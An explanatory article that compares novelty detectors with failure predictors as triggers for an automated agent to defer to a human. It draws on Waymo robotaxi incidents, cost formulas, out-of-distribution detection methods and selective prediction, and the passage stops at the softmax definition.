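# Novelty detection and competence estimation as triggers for an agent to defer

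## Unfamiliar inputs, likely failures and the decision to defer

An automated agent defers when it hands a decision or control to a human or another expert instead of acting itself. For example, a diagnostic program can pass a scan to a radiologist, and a driverless car can stop and ask a remote operator what is in front of it. To defer at the right moments, the agent needs a trigger, which consists of a score for each input and a threshold at which it defers.

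Researchers have built deferral triggers from novelty detectors, which score how much an input differs from the agent's training data, and from competence estimators, which estimate the probability that the agent will succeed on the input. The two often agree because machine-learning models tend to do worse on inputs far from their training data, and engineers have often used novelty as a proxy for failure. But agents handle many unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some ordinary ones, so a trigger based only on novelty will sometimes make the agent defer on inputs it could have handled and miss inputs on which it will fail.

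### One robotaxi, four cases

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When the driving system is unsure, it sends a question to a person called a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the system can use or reject the agent's answer. The car itself therefore starts the deferral, and the fleet's record includes an example of each possible outcome.

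Most driving is familiar, and Waymo's driverless cars handle it. By Waymo's count, they had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than an average human driver would have over the same distance. Asking a human a question on an ordinary trip mostly wastes that person's time.

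School buses are familiar too, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars stopped for their flashing red lights and then sometimes drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The system would infer that the car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo then received twelve citations before it finished rolling out a corrected release in mid-November.

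In the opposite case, the situation is unusual but the agent already has the right behaviour for it. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which their software treats as four-way stops. The software was designed to handle a single dark signal, but a whole district of them was unusual. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that slow responses in some cases added to the congestion.

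On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable, and proceeded at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the hazard but did not stop or ask what to do. Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, but the problem has continued. In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm, and the company paused service in the city, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

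A trigger based only on novelty would have correctly deferred at the flood and correctly carried on during the ordinary trips. But it would have asked needless questions at the dark signals and failed to ask any at the school buses. The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" here reflect how common a scene is on the road, because these accounts contain no information about what the driving system trained on. Some scenes are hard to label. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described eleven incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, which were part of the reason for recalls that appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A closed lane could arguably be either familiar or unfamiliar to a fleet with that much driving behind it.

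### The training distribution and the model scope

Novelty is a relation between an input and the training data, while competence is a relation between an input and a particular agent.

Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for an input x, and f(x) the answer that a given model f returns. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of the model as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

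D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

They contrast this with the in-distribution domain, D_ID, which contains the inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Everything outside it is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The scope, D_f, depends on the model, while D_ID does not. Training a second network on the same data, with a different architecture or starting weights, leaves D_ID unchanged but will very likely change the scope. In the school bus example, a software release in August took some encounters out of the agent's scope and another in November put them back, though the buses had not changed. Retraining on new data changes both sets, but not necessarily in the same way. For example, more footage of floods makes floods familiar but doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for them.

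D_ID and D_f can differ in two ways. Inputs outside D_ID but inside D_f are unfamiliar, but the model gets them right, so rejecting them reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job. Inputs inside D_ID but outside D_f look ordinary, but the model gets them wrong. Even a perfect novelty detector accepts them, as it did in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues.

Scope is a yes-or-no matter because a fixed model is either right or wrong on a fixed input with one correct answer. Competence is a probability because a trigger has no access to the correct answer and can at best estimate the chance that x lies in D_f given what it can observe. Where the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, as in most tasks with many steps, the probability of success lies between 0 and 1 even with complete knowledge of the input.

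The boundary of D_ID is not clearly defined. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that gets 94% of its ordinary test pictures right. Its accuracy falls to 80% when the pictures are brightened by a factor of two, and to 38% at a factor of four. At some brightness the pictures became out-of-distribution, but where to draw the line is a choice. The model's errors, however, can be counted using labelled data.

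### Kinds of unfamiliarity and kinds of rejection

Brightening is an instance of covariate shift, in which the inputs change in appearance or frequency but the agent could still give the correct answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention the change from handwritten to typed characters, and from photographs to cartoons. With a new-class input, the correct answer is not one the agent can give. For example, a classifier that can only answer "truck" or "car" will always be wrong about a dog.

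This affects how far one can trust a novelty detector. A classifier can't correctly label an input from a class it doesn't know, so every correct detection of a new class also catches a failure. Under covariate shift, the system may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so detecting one doesn't always catch a failure. Agents that choose actions rather than labels mostly face covariate shift, because the right action is usually one they can already take. A car can stop no matter what appears on the road. Similarly, the flood was unusual, but the right response was already available.

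*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer, which it calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the relation between input and answer. The classes may overlap there, or the model may be too simple for the task, like a straight line fitted to a curved boundary, and more data will not fix either problem. Novelty rejection applies to inputs very different from the training examples, which can result from gaps in the training set, a broken sensor, changing conditions or tampering.

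A rejector that runs before the model has only the input, so it can do little more than compare that input with the training set. Engineers therefore typically use this design only for novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection also requires the model's output.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to identify both ambiguous and novel inputs in tasks with two possible labels. The method tries each label in turn and computes the share of known examples that look at least as odd as the new input would with that label. It keeps the label if the share exceeds a chosen level ε. If exactly one label remains, the model answers. If both remain, the input is ambiguous, and if neither does, the paper classifies it as novel.

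An empty set is evidence of novelty but not proof, because ordinary inputs can also produce one. On data like the training data, the full version of the method leaves out the true label with probability exactly ε. If ε is 10% and the classifier gives a single wrong label only 2% of the time, the remaining 8% must be empty sets, all on ordinary inputs. Neither kind of rejection helps much when a model makes a confident error on a familiar input.

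### Measuring a trigger

Deferral is meant to avoid failures, so the event to detect is a failure by the agent. Recall is then the share of the agent's failures on which the trigger fires, and precision is the share of deferrals on which the agent would have failed. Both depend on the threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general form of OOD detection as flagging an input x when its score s(x, f) reaches a level λ. Lowering λ raises recall but usually reduces precision.

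AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result depends on which cases count as positive, so a score can have an AUROC of 1 for telling novel inputs from familiar ones and a poor AUROC for telling failures from successes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current metrics largely treat the two tasks independently, though a deployed system faces both at once. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

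AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks tasks by their risk of failure. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often tasks fail, so that about one in ten tasks given a 10% chance of failure does fail. Halving all of a calibrated predictor's scores would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the scores would then be half the actual failure rates. This wouldn't matter if the agent only had to send the fifty riskiest tasks to a human, but it matters when the agent has to compare the chance of failure with a price.

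### When asking pays

The comparison is easy to derive. Let p_A be the probability that the agent fails on a given input and p_H the probability that the human fails on it. Let L be the cost of a failure and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts, the expected cost is p_A × L. If it defers, the expected cost is c + p_H × L. Deferring is cheaper when p_A × L > c + p_H × L, and dividing by L gives the rule:

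defer when p_A > p_H + c / L

Suppose a failure loses 100 units of value, asking a human loses 5, and the human fails 2% of the time. The agent should then defer only if its own chance of failing is above 0.02 + 5/100, or 7%. An agent with a 6% chance of failing should go ahead, even though the human fails a third as often.

Several published results take this form. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) holds that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the consultation fee. When c is zero, the rule is to leave the decision to whoever is more likely to be right, which *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves optimal for any number of experts. When p_H is zero, the rule is to answer only if the probability of the most likely label is high enough, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. In "learning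 to defer", researchers train systems to make the comparison from data.

Novelty can enter the formula only as evidence about one of its terms, usually p_A. It may also bear on p_H, since an input that is unfamiliar to the machine can also be unfamiliar to the human.

The other quantities, such as p_H, deserve as much attention as p_A and are harder to pin down than the notation suggests. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US accident investigator NTSB, reports these as preliminary findings. The trigger had fired on the right input, two months after the software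 fix, but the human gave the wrong answer.

The burden of asking, c, also varies. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. That may be ample if requests arrive independently. But an event that is unfamiliar to one car in a city is unfamiliar to all of them, so a novelty trigger tends to fire across the fleet at once, and c rises just as the requests arrive. The rate of requests on a normal day is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies the office approached refused to disclose it. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell what thresholds the companies have in effect chosen.

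Finally, the loss from a failure, L, depends on the situation. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold in the example drops from 7% to 2.5%. A single fixed threshold is therefore wrong for an agent whose mistakes range from hesitating at a junction to making an error while driving past children.

### A thousand tasks

An invented example compares the two kinds of trigger at the prices above. An agent faces 1,000 tasks. It fails on 5% of the 900 familiar tasks (45 failures) and 30% of the 100 unfamiliar ones (30 failures). If it never defers, its 75 failures cost 7,500.

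With a perfect novelty detector, the agent defers all 100 unfamiliar tasks, which catches 30 of the 75 failures and makes 70 needless deferrals. The detector has an AUROC of 1 for novelty, but for failures its AUROC is about 0.66, with a recall of 40% and a precision of 30%. Each deferral costs 5 for the question and, on average, 2 for the human's own mistakes, so the 100 deferrals cost 700. The 45 failures on familiar tasks still cost 4,500, which brings the total to 5,200.

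A perfect failure predictor defers 75 tasks, all of which the agent would have failed. At 7 each, the total is 525.

The comparison somewhat overstates the failure predictor's advantage because it assumes that the human fails on only 2% of the tasks that the agent would fail, and those may well be the hard ones. If the human fails on 20% of them, the total rises to 1,875. Real failure predictors are also far from perfect, but they need not be very good to achieve a lower total than the novelty detector here. One that catches 60% of the failures with the same 30% precision as the novelty detector makes 150 deferrals and misses 30 failures, for a total of 4,050.

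The novelty detector is still useful. If the agent knows only whether a task is familiar, then under the rule it should defer unfamiliar tasks, whose 30% failure rate is above the 7% threshold, and keep familiar ones, whose 5% failure rate is below it. The detector's gain of 2,300 arises because novelty happens to be good evidence of failure for this agent.

Suppose a better model replaces the agent and fails on only 4% of the unfamiliar tasks. The tasks and the detector are unchanged, and the detector still picks out all 100 unfamiliar tasks without a mistake.

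| Policy | Expected cost if unfamiliar tasks fail 30% of the time | Expected cost if they fail 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 7,500 | 4,900 |
| Defer every task | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Perfect novelty detector | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Perfect failure predictor | 525 | 343 |

Deferring an unfamiliar task now incurs a loss of 7 to avoid an expected loss of 4. Over the 1,000 tasks, the novelty trigger adds 300 to the total loss compared with using no trigger. Its AUROC for failure falls to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, because the new agent fails slightly less often on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. The detector would still score perfectly against novelty labels, so someone would discover the added loss only by counting the new agent's failures on unfamiliar tasks.

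## How novelty detectors score an input

The thousand-task example assumed a perfect novelty detector. A real detector usually has to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It gives each input a score, such as a density, a distance or a reconstruction error, that tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass.

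### Density models

A density model takes the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns log p(x), the logarithm of the probability density at that input. Training adjusts the model to make the training examples as probable as possible. Inputs with a low density count as novel, on the assumption that the agent saw too few similar examples to decide reliably.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested that reasoning in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and it failed. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned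 a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of image it had trained on. Two other types of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images filled with a single value had the highest likelihood, at 0.589.

Even a perfect model can assign a higher average log-likelihood to unfamiliar data than to its training data. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned exactly that distribution. Then log p(x) = −0.92 − x²/2, which averages −0.92 − v/2 over any data with mean 0 and variance v. The average is −1.42 for the training data, where v = 1, and about −0.92 for unfamiliar data packed tightly around zero, with v = 0.01.

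Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar result for images. Let p* be the training distribution, q the unfamiliar one, Σ the covariance of each, and x₀ a mean that the two share. To second order, the difference in average log-likelihood is

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Near a peak of the density the curvature, ∇² log p, is negative. If the unfamiliar data also vary less than the training data, the second factor is negative too, and the product is positive. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Turning images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts. The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, and the full calculation covers only a restricted type of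 Glow model.

In many dimensions, almost no data may fall near the point of highest density. Samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions have lengths close to √d, which is about 55 for an image with 3,072 pixel values, so practically none land near the origin, where the density is highest. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether likelihoods are typical of the training data instead of just high, which detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. But typicality depends on which property one checks. Li and colleagues point out that the origin is very atypical in its length but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

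Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) offer a rival explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They attribute the failure to models that have misestimated the true density, and they prove that no detector can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. If misestimation is the cause, better density models should be better detectors. The evidence so far is discouraging, because when Li and colleagues trained density models of several sizes on photographs of celebrities, detection of CIFAR-10 images at first improved with the fit and then got worse.

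Whether a detector catches a failure depends on which inputs it uses as well as how it scores them. When dust or debris blocks a rain gauge, the gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compares methods that also use readings from neighbouring stations. One fits a joint normal distribution to the whole network and computes how probable a station's reading is given all the others, so a zero in the middle of a rainstorm becomes improbable. In simulations, these methods worked well on isolated blockages but struggled with large clusters of them, which a dust storm could cause.

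### Distance in feature space

A trained classifier turns an image into a vector of features, z, in its second-to-last layer, and chooses a label from those. Feature-based detectors measure how far z lies from the features of the training images. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, adapted for this purpose:

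M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is a single covariance matrix for all the classes. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so a high score means the input is familiar. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a displacement less weight in directions where the features normally vary more. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a displacement of 10 adds 100 to the distance along the first and only 1 along the second.

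This score had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the pair of collections on which the density models had failed. The AUROC rose to 0.991 when Lee and colleagues combined the scores from several layers and slightly perturbed each input. However, performance varies greatly between classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two networks trained to label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The more accurate network (87.1%) missed 58.2% of a set of unfamiliar images, while the other (84.5%) missed 31.3%.

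Müller and Hein trace the difference to the formula's assumption that each class forms a normally distributed cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If this were true, feature vectors of the same class would have nearly the same length. In the network with the high miss rate, the lengths varied widely, and images with short vectors received small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black images activate few features, so they produce short vectors and often pass as familiar. Rescaling every vector to length one before computing the means and covariance consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best of them had a miss rate of 18.4%.

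Anyone who replaces the classifier should measure the detector again. Across 56 networks, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes over 20% of the variance in detection performance to the particular pairing of network and detector. Training methods that made a good classifier more accurate sometimes made detection worse.

### One-class methods

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, dispenses with classes. It trains a network φ to map all the training inputs close to a fixed centre c, and the novelty score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². In one version the loss for each training input, as given in *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023), is

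νR² + max(0, ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²)

The first term penalises a large sphere of radius R, and the second penalises inputs that fall outside it. The value of R that minimises the average training loss leaves a share ν of the training inputs outside the sphere, so setting ν to 0.05 leaves out about 5% of them. A simpler version drops R and minimises only the distance to the centre.

The network can satisfy that simpler objective perfectly by mapping every input to c, which makes it useless for detecting novelty. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent this collapse as a recurring question for the whole family of methods. The original method restricts the network's architecture, and *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) replaces those restrictions with an extra penalty during training. Even without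 collapse, the training inputs may not fill the sphere. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) found a large empty region inside a sphere that Deep SVDD had learned. An unfamiliar input mapped to that region is classified as ordinary, even though no training input is near it.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The novelty score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂. The hope is that a network that has learned to compress one kind of input will rebuild other kinds badly.

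Reconstruction error is a poor novelty score when the network learns to rebuild images in general. Li and colleagues took a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) trained on ImageNet and added noise to pictures of textures that were not in its training data. The model often restored these pictures accurately, so its error was useless for detecting them, though the error worked reasonably well for detecting photographs of plants and animals from a nature site. In robotics, reconstruction methods can be simple and easy to interpret but handle noisy data and patterns over time poorly, according to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026).

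Agents that plan often have a world model, which predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action. A detector can then score the predicted state before the agent acts. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) analyses how this can fail when the predicted state changes too little with the action. Suppose an action differs from a demonstrated one by 5 units, and each unit moves the true next state by at least 1 and the predicted state by at most 0.1. The true state then moves by at least 5 and the predicted state by at most 0.5, so the prediction is wrong by at least 4.5, minus any error it already had for the demonstrated action. The detector may well accept the predicted state anyway, because it is still close to familiar ones.

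### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can also train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree about an input. The usual score subtracts the average uncertainty of the members from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction:

disagreement = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two models both give even odds on two labels, the averaged prediction and each model's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one model gives the first label a probability of 1 and the other does the same for the second label, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit but each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. The score separates inputs that are ambiguous to every model from inputs for which the training data did not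 determine the answer.

Training an ensemble on more familiar data reduces disagreement among its members, even about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution over the final-layer weights of a network that labelled airplanes, dogs and trucks, which works like an ensemble with infinitely many members. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection deteriorated towards the level of a single model. In the limit, the members would agree on every input, including unfamiliar ones.

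### Missing familiar features

Many detectors that use a classifier may respond only to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones, an idea called the familiarity hypothesis. For example, a network trained on vehicles has features that respond to wheels and windscreens but probably none that respond to fur. A dog then scores as novel because few of the vehicle features respond. If the hypothesis is right, a truck half hidden behind a wall should cause a false alarm, and a dog standing next to a fully visible truck should go undetected.

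*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports experiments that agree with the hypothesis. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than visual noise, which has less in common with the training images. This is fairly weak support, because almost any detector based on similarity would have more trouble with similar inputs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* reports the same tendency under the name "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) provides stronger support. Its method adds a score for parts of the input that the familiar features leave unexplained. Adding this score reduced the number of missed anomalies, so the familiar features had been leaving out useful information.

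### The criticism by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong quantity. Feature methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Logit methods use the classifier's raw output for each label, called a logit, to measure how uncertain the label is. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

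In one experiment, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had favoured features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and features that distinguish cats from dogs would not have helped with that task, so the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats in the network's feature space.

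Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, which a real detector does not have. On four ImageNet networks, even the oracle could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no feature-based method can remove, but the experiment bounds only linear scores. The Mahalanobis distance is quadratic, and a more flexible classifier trained on the same labels might beat the oracle, which they call a proxy for the best possible method. The shortfall shrank slowly as networks got larger, and it was still over 5% for the largest one tested.

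Most detectors fell well short of the oracle because distance counts every feature, including the many that do not help tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept however many gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

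Logit methods made errors on both familiar and novel inputs. Photographs containing several objects scored as novel, although they came from the training distribution, because the classifier was unsure which object to name. Striped textures were not in the training data but received confident labels, and every logit method performed at about chance on them. Maximum softmax probability, which scores an input by the probability of its top label, had an average miss rate of 66.5% across 14 networks and three collections.

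The usual remedies had drawbacks or worked only in some cases. Training the network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for unfamiliar inputs that resembled the examples in it. A network whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles as foreign but not hamsters, which were closer to porcupines, one of its ordinary classes.

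Density models do not use labels, so they avoid these problems, but Li and colleagues object to them as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is out-of-distribution depend on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly scores points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model whose mean is far to the left of both distributions fits the data badly, but it ranks points by how far right they are, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible here.

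Later work mostly supports the criticism of classifier-based detectors. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors with a linear classifier that was given the labels, much like the oracle, in 19 settings covering images, documents and text. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Balachandran also found that a benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 because the class meant to be unfamiliar was in its training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

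*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Li and colleagues about classifiers but is more favourable to generative models, which include density models. On recordings of the brain's electrical activity, only generative methods protected against model failure by flagging unfamiliar samples. The two kinds of method had complementary strengths, and the paper recommends evaluating a detector together with performance on the task it is meant to protect.

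### Does the criticism apply to predicting errors?

A deferral trigger has to detect failures, whatever the origin of the input, so only part of the criticism carries over.

If a classifier has no dog class, it will mislabel every dog, so each dog the detector misses is also a missed failure. Under covariate shift, a miss can be harmless. If a brightened photograph of a cat produces the same features as an ordinary one, the detector will not flag it, but the classifier will still label it "cat". Li and colleagues observe that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes. When the detector is used to trigger deferral, missing these changes avoids needless questions.

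The criticism partly reverses when the input is ambiguous. If the training data included both cats and dogs, a blurred photograph that could be either is a false alarm for a novelty detector. But the classifier is more likely than usual to be wrong about it, so a trigger should respond. The same applies to the truck half hidden behind a wall. The exception is a photograph of several objects, any of which would be an acceptable answer, because the classifier can be uncertain and still be right.

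*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists threats to a classifier: an input may lie near the boundary between two classes, in a region where the training labels are unreliable, or in a region with little training data, or it may belong to a class that was absent from training. Label uncertainty is a natural signal for the first two, and novelty for the others. A score that is poor at identifying where an input came from can therefore still predict error fairly well, though how well has to be measured.

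### The case for novelty detection

The strongest practical argument for novelty detection is that it needs no failure data. A new agent may have no record of failures, and some failures, such as driving a car into a flood, are too dangerous to cause deliberately. Ordinary inputs are available from the start of training. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* describes a robotics method called FAIL-Detect, which learns signals that correlate with failure and sets its thresholds without any labelled failures. The paper argues, however, that engineers can often collect failures easily during training and could use them to improve detection. This is plausible for minor failures, such as a robot dropping a box, but much less so for dangerous ones like the flooded road.

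Novelty detectors can also flag hazards that nobody has labelled. A model that learns from past failures may assign a low risk to a kind of failure absent from its records, while a novelty detector can flag a hazard the first time it appears, though it may also miss it, as the dogs showed. But Li and colleagues themselves doubt that engineers can assemble representative examples of the unfamiliar in a field such as autonomous driving, where the surprises are different each time. This weakens the case for training on known surprises and leaves a role for detectors that don't need such examples.

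The lack of failure data makes the threshold hard to choose. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary inputs makes the agent defer on the other 5%. In the thousand-task example, that would be 45 of the 900 familiar tasks, at a cost of 7 each, or 315 in total. Ordinary data can't show how many failures the trigger prevents. The deferral rule needs a probability of failure, but a novelty detector provides only a density or a distance. Engineers can build a novelty trigger before they have seen the agent fail, but they need some record of its failures to judge whether the trigger prevents enough of them to justify the deferrals.

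## Selective prediction and learning to defer

A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and those probabilities are evidence about whether its answer is wrong. In selective prediction, the agent uses such evidence as a confidence score, answering when the score passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. If the score is a probability of being right, the agent can weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the penalty for abstaining, a comparison C. K. Chow worked out in 1970.

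### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs a fixed amount ε, whatever the input. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the correct label for input x is y. An agent that answers with label k is wrong with probability 1 − p(k | x), so its best answer is the most probable label. The two options then cost

answering: 1 − max_y p(y | x)
abstaining: ε

and answering is cheaper when

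max_y p(y | x) > 1 − ε

In the thousand-task example, the penalty was 100 for a failure and 7 for each deferral, so ε is 0.07 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 93% sure. This is the deferral rule from the first section, with the human's errors included in a constant deferral penalty. With two possible labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the agent should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

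The rule needs the true probabilities, which are hard to obtain in practice (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*). The costs can be just as hard to determine. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot disengaging. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and try to answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

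### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The predictor f returns a label for every input. The selector g returns 1 if the agent should answer and 0 if it should abstain, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Two formulas describe how the pair performs:

coverage: φ = E[g(x)]
selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / φ

E is an average over inputs, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Coverage, φ, is the share of inputs that the agent answers, so dividing by φ makes R the error rate on those inputs. Chow's expected cost per input is then R × φ + ε × (1 − φ).

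Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and moving the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve. The example below uses ten invented predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Each row shows what happens if the agent answers that input and all those above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
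| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

The curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and rises unevenly to 30%, the predictor's error rate when it answers every input. The jump comes from one confident mistake, which the agent can avoid only by giving up all but three of its answers. At ε = 0.07, keeping only those three gives the lowest expected loss, 0.049 per input, compared with 0.121 at 70% coverage.

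The area under the curve summarises performance over all thresholds, and lower is better. Averaging the ten risks gives an area of 0.153. A perfect selector would put the three errors last, for an area of 0.065, and a random order would give 0.3 on average. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) also uses a normalised area, which is 0 for the perfect selector and 1 for a random one. In this example, it is (0.153 − 0.065) / (0.3 − 0.065), or about 0.38. The unnormalised area depends on both the predictor and the selector, since a more accurate predictor lowers the whole curve, so a fair comparison of selectors keeps the predictor fixed.

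### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest confidence score comes free with most neural classifiers. The network produces a logit z_k for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

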